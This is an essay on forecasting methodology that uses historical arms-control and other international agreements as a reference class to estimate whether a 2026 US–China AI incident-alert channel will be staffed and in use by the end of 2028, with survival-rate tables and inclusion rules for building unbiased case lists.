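# Choosing historical agreements as a reference class for forecasting AI accords

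## What an AI accord is and what about it can be forecast

An AI accord is any agreement between governments about artificial intelligence, from a summit declaration to a binding treaty. Governments have made a good number of them since November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In one of the newest, from September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. This incident channel is a useful test case for forecasting because nobody yet knows how it will turn out.

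Most AI accords are too new to have much of a record. To predict whether governments will keep one, and for how long, a forecaster has to look at older agreements such as arms control treaties, environmental conventions and hotlines. These agreements are the reference class, and the share of them in which the outcome occurred is the base rate. Both depend on how the forecaster defines the outcome, which is harder than it seems for international agreements.

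### The outside view and the reference class problem

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases came out. They argued that people rely on the particulars of a case even when these predict very little. Forecasting from the particulars was later called the "inside view", and forecasting from the base rate the "outside view". Kahneman's favourite example was a school curriculum that he and some colleagues expected to finish writing in about two years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

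Kahneman and Tversky's forecasting procedure uses both the reference class and the particulars of the case. The forecaster picks a class, finds its average, makes an intuitive estimate for the case, judges how well estimates of that kind have predicted outcomes before, and then moves the estimate back towards the average. If m is the class average, e the intuitive estimate and r the predictive power of such estimates (0 for none, 1 for perfect), the corrected forecast is m + r(e − m). For example, if 60% of similar agreements lasted, a China specialist feels 90% sure that this one will, and r is 0.3, the forecast is 69%. For AI accords, r is probably low, since hardly anyone has a track record of forecasting them.

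All of this takes m as given, but m is hard to determine. The incident channel is a crisis hotline between rivals, a US–China agreement, a non-binding promise and an AI accord, and each of those classes has its own rate. John Venn had noticed by 1876 that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. That advice helps an insurer with a million policyholders, but it helps much less here, because the narrowest class (US–China AI incident channels) has one member and no outcome, and "hotlines between rivals" and "US–China agreements" overlap without either being narrower than the other.

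Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that changing the interpretation of probability does not avoid the reference class problem, because every standard interpretation that gives any guidance meets it in some form. He suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic. "The chance that the channel lasts, given that it is a hotline between rivals" is then well defined, but a forecaster must still decide which condition to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023), which examines a dispute over single-case predictions, similarly concludes that calling probabilities degrees of belief solves nothing until one knows which objective facts ought to constrain the belief.

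According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when someone makes a great many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. These tools don't help much with AI accords, because forecasters have a few dozen cases at best. They have to argue for the reference classes they choose, and they should expect to end up with several.

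### Legal forms, from treaty to telephone line

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the parties call it. Once negotiators settle the text, states sign it. Signing normally obliges a state only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to be bound. States that decide to be bound then ratify the treaty. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification.

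Entry into force then depends on the threshold the drafters chose. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. The ratification gap is the share of signatories that have not completed the domestic steps needed to ratify. The United States counts toward that gap for the Vienna Convention itself, which it signed in 1970 and never ratified.

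A party that wants to leave a treaty usually has to give notice, which in arms control is often three or six months. If the treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention sets a default of twelve months, which applies only if the party has a right to withdraw.

An executive agreement is also binding under international law, but a US president makes it without the two-thirds Senate vote, either on presidential authority or under a statute. The great majority of modern US international agreements take this form. Executive agreements are easier to abandon than Senate-approved treaties, but by less than one might expect, since presidents have left those treaties on their own authority too, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

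Political declarations are soft law, meaning that governments commit to them publicly but are not legally bound. Governments do not ratify them and can drop them without giving notice. This matters for forecasting because governments usually stop acting on a declaration without formally ending it, which leaves no end date to record.

A working channel consists of contact points and a procedure for using them, with or without a binding text. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 rested on a signed memorandum and was running about ten weeks after the signing. The incident channel has a weaker basis. Washington announced it in a fact sheet on Xi Jinping's state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026), and Beijing announced it in a separate statement. A treaty looks unlikely soon. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue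 and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Some accords have less in writing than that. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying at one point in the interview that the understanding covered "any military decisions", and at another that it covered only the launch of a "major military operation". Those are very different commitments, and an observer with only Bessent's account could not score compliance with either.

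### Four outcomes that forecasters run together

"Will the accord succeed?" can mean at least four things: whether governments will reach it, whether they will comply with it, whether it will last, or whether it will change what they do. Historically, agreements have succeeded at very different rates depending on which of these is measured.

The rate at which governments make agreements is the hardest to estimate, because failed proposals leave few records. It also depends on when the forecaster starts counting. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials proposed the system to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026 and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Within a week both governments had announced a channel. A forecaster would count this as a fast success if the count started at the proposal, but as a slow one if it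 started with the first calls for such a channel.

A forecasting question also needs to define when an accord has been "made". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. The White House fact sheet appeared within hours. On that evidence, a question asking whether the summit would produce "an AI agreement" could have resolved either way, since an announced channel is an agreement but perhaps not a formal one. The question also needs to specify whether agreeing to set up a channel is enough or the channel must exist. On 10 November, Bessent was still saying that the two sides "had agreed to establish" the line, as paraphrased in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

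Compliance rates are high. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in the 1960s that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, and later scholars have mostly accepted this but disputed what it means. Formal exit is also uncommon. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals and denunciations between 1945 and 2004. By comparison, there were more than 5,000 multilateral treaties, most of which had many parties that could have left.

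Treaties have a weaker record of changing behaviour. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) pooled 224 studies of treaty effects and concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. A forecaster using the same body of treaties could therefore reach a high or low estimate, depending on which of the four outcomes the question is about.

### Why high compliance can mean very little

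In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took the high compliance rates as good news. They argued that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign, and that when states fall short, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. On their view, help, clarification and transparency therefore do more good than sanctions, which governments seldom use.

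*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) objects that governments choose what to sign, and mostly sign what they were going to do anyway. The paper does not dispute the compliance rates, but they leave out depth, which is how far an agreement requires a party to depart from what it would have done without it. Drivers would fully comply with a 200 km/h speed limit on a country lane even without police, but that wouldn't show that police are useless for enforcing lower limits.

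A simple model shows why deeper promises need stronger enforcement. Two governments each promise restraint of depth d every year. Each gains b·d from the other's restraint and loses c·d² from its own, a loss that grows faster than d. A government that cheats avoids this loss each year until the other finds out, after which both stop for good. If each government values next year at a fraction δ of this year, and cheating takes n years to discover, a government does better by keeping its promise only when d ≤ δⁿ·b/c. A shallow promise meets this condition for almost any values of b, c, δ and n. With δ at 0.9, the deepest promise that holds is 0.9·b/c if discovery takes one year and about 0.59·b/c if it takes five. A record of shallow promises is therefore weak evidence about whether deep ones would hold under the same weak enforcement.

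The selection effect shows up in data too. Beth Simmons (2000) found that countries that accepted the International Monetary Fund's rule against restricting current payments mostly kept to it, and she credited the legal commitment. When Jana von Stein (2005) accounted for countries signing when they are already prepared to comply, most of the commitment's apparent effect disappeared.

The Chayeses' side can reasonably reply that shallow agreements sometimes deepen. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, began with partial cuts and later became a phase-out. A forecaster can accept this and still not treat a compliance rate as a measure of effect. The 1996 argument's definition of depth seems to me to face no serious challenge, but there is less evidence on how often shallow agreements deepen.

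The incident channel is about as shallow as an accord can be. As Stan pointed out, the White House did not define "incident" in its fact sheet, so neither government has a clear duty to report any particular event. Both could report nothing until 2028 and still comply fully. Forecasting compliance would therefore be useless, because the probability is close to 100%.

### The arithmetic of survival

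An agreement survives if, after a stated number of years, it is still in force and in use and its main parties are still in it. Survival can be modeled with an annual exit rate h, the chance that an agreement that has lasted until a given year ends or loses a main party during that year. If h is constant, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t.

| Annual exit rate | To the end of 2028 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
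|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 3% | 93% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 5% | 89% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 79% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 60% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

The 2028 column covers about 2.3 years, counted from the announcement in late September 2026. The choice between 3% and 10% changes the answer by 14 percentage points over that period and by 39 over ten years, so disputes about the right class matter more for long forecasts.

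The estimate of h is the number of exits divided by the total years that all agreements in the class were at risk of exit, so five exits in 100 agreement-years give 5%. This estimate is imprecise for young classes. For example, 20 agreement-years without an exit are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an h of almost 14%.

h also isn't constant. It jumps when governments change or relations sour, and it differs between members of a class. Suppose half the agreements have an exit rate of 2% a year and half have 20%. After ten years 46% survive, whereas only 31% would survive if all had the average rate of 11%. The fragile agreements tend to end early, so h should be lower for an agreement that has already lasted a decade than for a new one like the incident channel.

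### A question that someone could settle

The formula also applies only to something that already exists, and it is not yet clear that the incident channel does. Its formal survival would also be too easy to forecast, since governments rarely abolish a line they have announced. A better question is whether the channel will be staffed and in use on 31 December 2028.

"Staffed" should mean that each government has assigned an office or named officials to receive alerts. "In use" should mean that at least one alert, other message or scheduled test passed through the channel during 2028. Tests have to count because hotlines exist for rare events, and a year with regular tests but no alerts is a sign that the channel works.

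The wording must also still apply if the line is renamed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House referring to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", and China's State Council referring to "AI incidents". A successor line between the same governments for the same purpose should count, whatever it is called. A session of the US–China AI dialogue, which the two governments set up at the same summit, should not count, and neither should a military hotline. The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so a careless resolver could easily mistake a military hotline for the AI line.

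The best evidence would be a statement from both governments, or from one without contradiction from the other, that the line is operating. Testimony to Congress or a named official's description of a test would also be enough, but another announcement that the two sides have agreed to set up a channel would not. By that standard, the line did not count as operating in mid-November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public on who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one.

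Published rules would be even stronger evidence. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account tied to Chinese state television, lists what the mechanism needs: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do when a side fails to report. It also says that negotiators had run short of time and planned to take up specifics in November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the talks only as "set for" that month. Agreed rules would make a yes more likely, but the question should not require them, because a line can work on an informal understanding.

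The remaining difficulty is that governments may run a crisis line without talking about it, and a resolver cannot wait for archives to open. The simplest rule is to accept evidence published up to 31 March 2029 and to resolve the question as no if none has appeared. This makes the forecast slightly too low as an estimate of whether the channel works, because a line that works in secret counts as a failure. A forecaster who wants to know whether the channel works should separately estimate how likely a working line is to produce public evidence.

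## Listing candidate agreements without favouring the famous ones

Once the question is settled, the forecaster needs past agreements to calculate a rate from. Most people would start with the ones they can think of, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, the Montreal Protocol and perhaps the 1963 hotline. A list made this way has two biases, which don't always push the rate in the same direction.

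Availability bias is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1973 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman read people lists of 39 names, 19 of them famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. About four in five participants thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous. People who list treaties from memory similarly tend to favour the famous ones. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That agreement resembles the incident channel more closely than any of the famous treaties do, but few people outside the field have heard of it.

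Survivorship bias arises when cases that ended drop off the list. The US State Department's register *Treaties in Force* contains only treaties that are still in force, so a forecaster who sampled from it would find that every treaty survives. Failed negotiations are even harder to find because they produce no treaty to register.

### The precedents that AI researchers cite

Research on AI governance relies heavily on a few nuclear precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The most popular institutional model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and Hatz cites ten works that discuss it as a model for AI. Researchers who write about military AI usually cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the START treaties on strategic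 weapons, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Those interested in the first years of a new technology cite the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal, rejected by the Soviet Union, to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body.

Hatz searched specifically for nuclear comparisons, so the review can't establish how often researchers use other precedents. But it shows that even within nuclear history, researchers choose from a short list.

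Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons mostly object that AI is too different. Nuclear weapons are one class of weapon, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies do most of the development, and nothing has yet produced agreement about the dangers of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

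Hatz replies that most uses of the nuclear analogy don't need a close likeness. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history, learn from its failures, and point out that governments once seriously considered very radical proposals. This is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it doesn't help with base rates. The Baruch Plan's failure is an equally good warning whether the plan was one of three proposals or one of fifty, but a forecaster needs to know how many there were. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote one of the main studies of the plan, also raise the problem of reasoning from a single case.

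### Three lists to sample from

Forecasters can avoid favouring famous agreements by drawing candidates from a list compiled without regard to fame. Statisticians call the list they draw from a sampling frame. Three such lists are useful here, though none fits AI accords well.

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University released a database of arms control agreements in June 2024 and extended it a year later, according to its page *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues analysed 128 agreements from the database, dating from 1817 to 2021, and found that nearly 40% have no oversight. By contrast, the IAEA, the INF Treaty, START and the chemical weapons convention all involve inspectors, so a list based on the AI literature would contain far too many inspected agreements.

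This is the best frame for security agreements, but it covers only arms control, and a forecaster has to add recent endings such as the expiry of New START in February 2026. Governments often negotiate a treaty to replace an earlier one, so many of the 128 agreements are related and the set carries less information than the same number of unrelated agreements would. The centre describes *AMC Data*, the project behind the database, as covering negotiations too, but the four datasets it lists all concern agreements.

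Barbara Koremenos took a random sample of the treaties that states have registered with the United Nations. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book *The Continent of International Law*, she points out that the well-known agreements are a tiny fraction of the total. About 500 agreements entered into force in 2013 alone, and the number in force, counting updates, approaches 200,000. Her sample has 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and includes both bilateral and multilateral treaties. UN registration began in 1945, so her sampling frame is essentially post-war.

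Random selection avoids favouring famous agreements, because an obscure fisheries treaty has the same chance of selection as a famous environmental convention. However, Koremenos built the sample to explain how states design agreements, so a forecaster who wants a survival rate would have to find out what became of each one. She also sampled within four subject areas, so the average over the whole sample is not the average over all treaties. She drew the sample from registered treaties, which leaves out political declarations and most informal channels, where most AI accords belong.

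### The general withdrawal rate

The third frame, Helfer's count of withdrawals from multilateral treaties, includes outcomes. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) later made a separate count that runs to 2010.

| | Helfer, 1945–2004 | Schmidt, 1945–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral treaties | 5,416 | 2,579 |
| Ratifications | 32,021 | 74,255 |
| Withdrawals | 1,547 | 1,430 |
| Withdrawals per 100 ratifications | 4.8 | 1.9 |

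Both counts draw on UN records, but Schmidt counts more than twice as many ratifications from fewer than half as many treaties. Six extra years can't account for that, so the two counts must include different things. A forecaster who uses either figure should treat it as uncertain by a factor of two or three.

The 4.8% covers sixty years, so it should not be read as an annual rate. Helfer gives withdrawals in each five-year period as a share of all ratifications up to then, and in ten of the twelve periods the share was between 0.5% and 1.3%. The chance of a given state leaving a given treaty was therefore roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year. For an agreement with two main parties, the chance of losing either one is twice that, or about 0.2% to 0.5% a year. At those rates, 95% to 98% of such agreements would keep both main parties for ten years.

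This is too optimistic for the incident channel. Helfer left out treaties between two states, and notes that withdrawals from them are much more common. Neither count can include a state that stops taking part without giving notice, which is how non-binding arrangements usually end. Helfer also couldn't tell whether some states leave more often than others. The *ExitUS Dataset* lists cases from 1945 to 2024 in which the United States ended its participation in or commitment to international institutions, but calculating a rate would require a matching list of the institutions it stayed in.

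Some errors instead overstate how often states abandon agreements. Many of Helfer's withdrawals are administrative, as when a state automatically leaves an old labour convention because it has ratified the revised one. Schmidt classed only 572 of the 1,430 withdrawals as unilateral (one state left while others remained bound), or 0.8 per 100 ratifications.

Withdrawals also cluster, since one state's exit makes others more likely. Helfer found that only 191 of the 5,416 treaties, or 3.5%, had ever lost a party, but the share was 14% for treaties from 1945–1949, which had had more than fifty years to lose one. The evidence on security treaties is very thin. Schmidt's data contain 244 of them, but they account for only nine of the 222 initial unilateral exits. The general rate is therefore most useful as a lower limit on the annual exit rate, and a forecaster who proposes a rate below 0.2%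 for an AI accord should have a very good reason.

### Proposals that never became agreements

All three frames begin with agreements that governments concluded, so they can't show how often proposals fail. No good published dataset seems to exist on what share of proposed agreements governments conclude.

Leaving out failed negotiations distorts a list of agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and counts as a survivor in any database, but it has no verification system. States spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added one, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Because the protocol never became an agreement, the list shows one success, while the full history has one success and one failure.

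Modest proposals that failed are usually forgotten, but the Baruch Plan is a well-known failure. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* describes the plans for international control of atomic energy as much more radical than other serious proposals, so the Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence of how often modest proposals fail.

For arms control, a partial remedy is the dataset in Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, which covers all agreements proposed since 1945 and gives dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far. A forecaster could use it to estimate what share of proposals governments signed and what share took effect. Both estimates would still depend on what counts as a proposal, since a line in a president's speech takes much less effort than a draft treaty.

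Whether a proposal counts as a failure would also depend on how long one waits. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, treats Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal as a failure. Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, and Moscow refused. In 1992, however, NATO members and former Warsaw Pact states signed an Open Skies treaty based on the same idea, so the proposal arguably succeeded if one allows forty years rather than ten.

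CNA's choice of cases is worth copying for studying what distinguishes failed agreements from successful ones. Besides Open Skies, CNA examined the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961, which worked for a time and then collapsed. But cases picked for their outcomes can't produce a base rate, because the researchers who picked them have in effect determined what share of them succeeded.

Failed proposals matter less for the incident channel because both governments have already announced it. The more important omissions are arrangements that governments announced but never carried out. In 2000, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to set up a joint centre in Moscow for sharing data on missile launches, but the centre never opened. START II, signed in 1993, never entered into force, and the START III framework of 1997 never became a treaty. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*,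 includes both in an account of what many arms controllers call the "golden era", noting that START II was never ratified. A forecaster who copied the names from such an account without checking them would count two agreements that never took effect.

### An illustrative example

Suppose governments made 60 agreements of some type, ten of which became famous, and a forecaster wants to know how many of the 60 were still in force after ten years.

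| | Still in force | Ended | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten famous treaties | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Fifty others | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Full list | 38 | 22 | 63% |

The list of famous agreements gives an annual exit rate of 2.2%, and the full list gives 4.5%. The chance of no exit differs by only five percentage points (95% against 90%) over the 2.3 years to the end of 2028, but by 17 points over ten years.

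The size of the bias depends on how much more likely a surviving agreement is to become famous than one that ended. Here 8 of the 38 survivors are famous (21%), against 2 of the 22 that ended (9%), so survivors are about 2.3 times as likely to be famous. The odds of survival among famous agreements are the true odds multiplied by that ratio. The true odds are 38 to 22, or about 1.7 to 1, and multiplying by 2.3 gives 4 to 1, or an 80% survival rate.

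The ratio can also be below one, because a treaty's collapse makes news while a working notification agreement may go decades without a headline. If agreements that ended were twice as likely to be remembered as survivors, the same 60 agreements would produce a famous list with a survival rate of about 46%. This could be happening in arms control, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START are all famous and have all ended. Since the direction of the error is unknown, a forecaster can't correct a list of famous treaties by lowering its survival rate a little.

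Suppose that governments also proposed 40 agreements that were never concluded. Then 60% of proposals led to an agreement, and only 38% led to one that lasted ten years. A forecaster could honestly report 80%, 63% or 38% from the same history, depending on which cases the list included.

### Rules to write down first

The best protection is to write the inclusion rules before looking up how the cases turned out. Schwab, in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, did something like this with the Alva Myrdal data. She kept agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from 1963 onwards that were signed by Russia, the United States or China, and excluded unilateral commitments.

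The main advantage of those rules is that anyone can apply them and get the same list. They suit her question about how nuclear agreements differ from others, but they would be wrong for the incident channel. For example, they would exclude one of the more obvious precedents, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea, which is about warships and aircraft.

For the incident channel, the rules might be these:

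1. Include every arrangement in which two rival governments undertake to warn or consult each other about dangerous incidents. Words like "major" or "landmark" should not appear in the rule, since they let fame back in.
2. Enter each case on the date when both governments announced it, even if nothing came of it. The incident channel was at that stage in September 2026, so its precedents should start there too.
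3. Accept any legal form. This means searching joint statements and newspaper archives as well as treaty registers.
4. Begin in 1945, and leave out anything too recent to have had 2.3 years in which to fail. A forecaster who is estimating an annual exit rate can keep the recent cases and count the years they have had.
5. Treat a renamed or replacement line for the same purpose as the same case, as the forecasting question does.
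6. Say which endings count. Many treaties have an end date from the start (over 80% of the economic agreements in Koremenos's sample do), and expiry on schedule is not the same as a walkout. For agreements with many parties, record the loss of a main party separately from the end of the agreement. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* notes that many regional powers leave an organisation and later return with little changed.
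7. Keep cases whose outcome is unknown, and calculate the rate twice, once as if they had all survived and once as if none had. If 12 of 20 lines were working, 4 had ended and 4 had left no evidence, the survival rate is somewhere between 60% and 80%.

If the rules produce more cases than the forecaster has time to research, a random sample is better than the best-documented cases, which will tend to be the famous ones. The forecaster should also date the list and keep the original. Someone will almost certainly remember a case that the rules missed. The forecaster can add it, but should give the reason and report the rate with and without it.

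## What the arms control record predicts

Arms control is a natural class to try first, because it contains most of the agreements that rival great powers have made about dangerous technology. Washington and Moscow each suspected the other of cheating and feared falling behind, yet they kept making agreements for nearly half a century. Washington and Beijing have similar suspicions of each other over AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) relies on nuclear precedents partly because no other field has as long a record of hostile superpowers building agreements they could verify when the stakes were this high.

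The main argument against using arms control as a reference class is that nuclear treaties limited objects that people could count. Even the hard cases had physical solutions. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI, since no test that experts generally accept can yet show in advance that a system will cause harm. Baker (2023) warns in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the difficulty of checking compliance could make AI agreements infeasible even if governments agreed on the rules. Another common objection is that most AI is privately owned, whereas governments owned their missiles and could order them destroyed.

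These are strong objections to using nuclear treaties to forecast a cap on AI training. They matter less for the incident channel, which sets no cap and so requires no counting. Private ownership could still hinder the channel, because Washington can't alert Beijing to an incident that an American company hasn't reported.

### How much oversight agreements have had

Wan and colleagues sorted the 128 agreements in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database into four levels of oversight. The highest level is verified compliance, in which an independent body has the right to inspect. The second is demonstrated compliance, in which states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. The third is consultation, in which parties can raise concerns but have no binding way to settle them. The lowest and largest level consists of the nearly 40% of agreements, about 50, that have no oversight. The 40%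 is a share of agreements, not of regulated weapons as one of the article's headings says, so a treaty covering thousands of warheads counts the same as one covering a few ships.

Another team coded the same 128 agreements by a different scheme, and its essay *Who watches the watchers* also describes hard verification as the exception. This supports the coding, but because both teams used the same database, it is little evidence of whether the sample is representative.

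Most agreements with verified compliance date from the 1990s, when governments made 17. They made none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The US–Russian treaty of 2002, for example, had no verification provisions and didn't define the warheads it limited. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability. That may be right, but the many treaties made after the Cold War also left less to negotiate for a while, and some of the inspections that began then, including those under the chemical weapons convention, continue today. The counts give a rough base rate for making such agreements. Two in twenty years is one a decade worldwide, so forecasters should start with a low probability that governments will soon agree to an AI accord with inspectors.

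The article also wrongly lists the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) among the agreements that built up independent inspection. The SALT agreements of the 1970s had no inspectors. Each side watched the other with its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, name SALT I as one of the treaties that legalised this kind of surveillance. In the same database they found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties.

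The United States and the Soviet Union supplied the inspectors for the INF and START treaties themselves. Thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A literal reading of "independent body" would therefore exclude these treaties from the top level as well. This matters for AI because a US–China accord would more plausibly rely on each side's own intelligence than on neutral inspectors.

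Arms control agreements with more intensive verification have not lasted longer. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for intensity of verification, using weights the researchers chose themselves. START I (59), New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (49) scored highest. The first three have ended, and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. The Biological Weapons Convention (19), the Antarctic Treaty (17) and the Seabed Treaty (14) scored low, and all three are still in force.

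Inspections probably don't make agreements end sooner. Governments insist on inspections when an agreement requires them to give up a lot, and those are also the agreements they most want to leave when circumstances change. The Seabed Treaty, by contrast, requires them to give up little.

### Ten nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow

The table below includes every US–Soviet or US–Russian agreement in the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) that limits nuclear weapons, nuclear explosions or missile defences, whether or not it took effect. Most of the exact dates come from a summary by the Arms Control Association.

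| Treaty | Signed | In force | Ended | How it ended | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | Oct 1977 | Expired on schedule | 5.0 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | June 2002 | US withdrew | 29.7 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974 | Dec 1990 | – | Still in force | 36.0 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | May 1976 | Dec 1990 | – | Still in force | 36.0 |
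| SALT II | June 1979 | Never | – | US stopped observing it in 1986 | 0 |
| INF Treaty | Dec 1987 | June 1988 | Aug 2019 | US withdrew | 31.2 |
| START I | July 1991 | Dec 1994 | Dec 2009 | Expired on schedule | 15.0 |
| START II | Jan 1993 | Never | June 2002 | Russia withdrew | 0 |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | May 2002 | June 2003 | Feb 2011 | New START replaced it | 7.7 |
| New START | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | Feb 2026 | Expired after its one extension | 15.0 |

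There are at least three reasonable ways to turn this into a survival rate.

| Method of counting | Cases | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each treaty, from entry into force | 8 | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| Each treaty, from signature | 10 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Successors merged, from entry into force | 6 | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Counting from entry into force leaves out SALT II and START II, which never took effect. This row's 50% survival rate at twenty years also depends on including the two treaties on nuclear explosions, which few people remember. Without them, the rate falls to 33%.

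Counting from signature adds SALT II and START II. It also counts the two explosion treaties as not in force for their first 16 and 14 years. The rate doesn't fall between ten and twenty years after signature because those two treaties took effect in that period, offsetting the end of START I and New START.

The merged row counts an agreement and its replacement as one case, as the rules for the incident channel do. START I, SORT and New START overlapped, so at least one of them was in force from December 1994 until February 2026. SALT I and SALT II also become one case, lasting from 1972 to 1986, because the two governments agreed to keep observing SALT I after it expired and then observed SALT II without ratifying it. Rivals have sometimes kept to limits that did not legally bind them, which is mildly encouraging for an incident channel set up without a treaty.

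Signature is the better starting point for the incident channel, since the two governments have announced it but may not yet have built it. Only five of the ten treaties were in force 2.3 years after signing, the length of the forecast period. But most of the delay came from ratification, which the channel doesn't need, so a 50% forecast based on that count is too pessimistic.

### Planned expiry and withdrawal

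Six of the eight treaties that took effect have ended, but only two of them because a party withdrew. Three reached the end of their term, and a successor replaced the sixth. The eight treaties were in force for a combined total of about 176 years. Counting all six endings gives an annual exit rate of 3.4%, and counting only the withdrawals gives 1.1%. At the higher rate, 71% of treaties would last ten years, compared with 89% at the lower rate. The lower rate suits the incident channel better, because neither government has set an end date for it.

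New START is hard to classify. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia had blocked inspections since August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. According to Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Russia still promised to keep to the main limits until the treaty expired, and the United States did the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. If the suspension counts as losing a main party, the exit rate rises from 1.1% to 1.7%. Survival at ten years doesn't change, because the treaty was already twelve years old by then.

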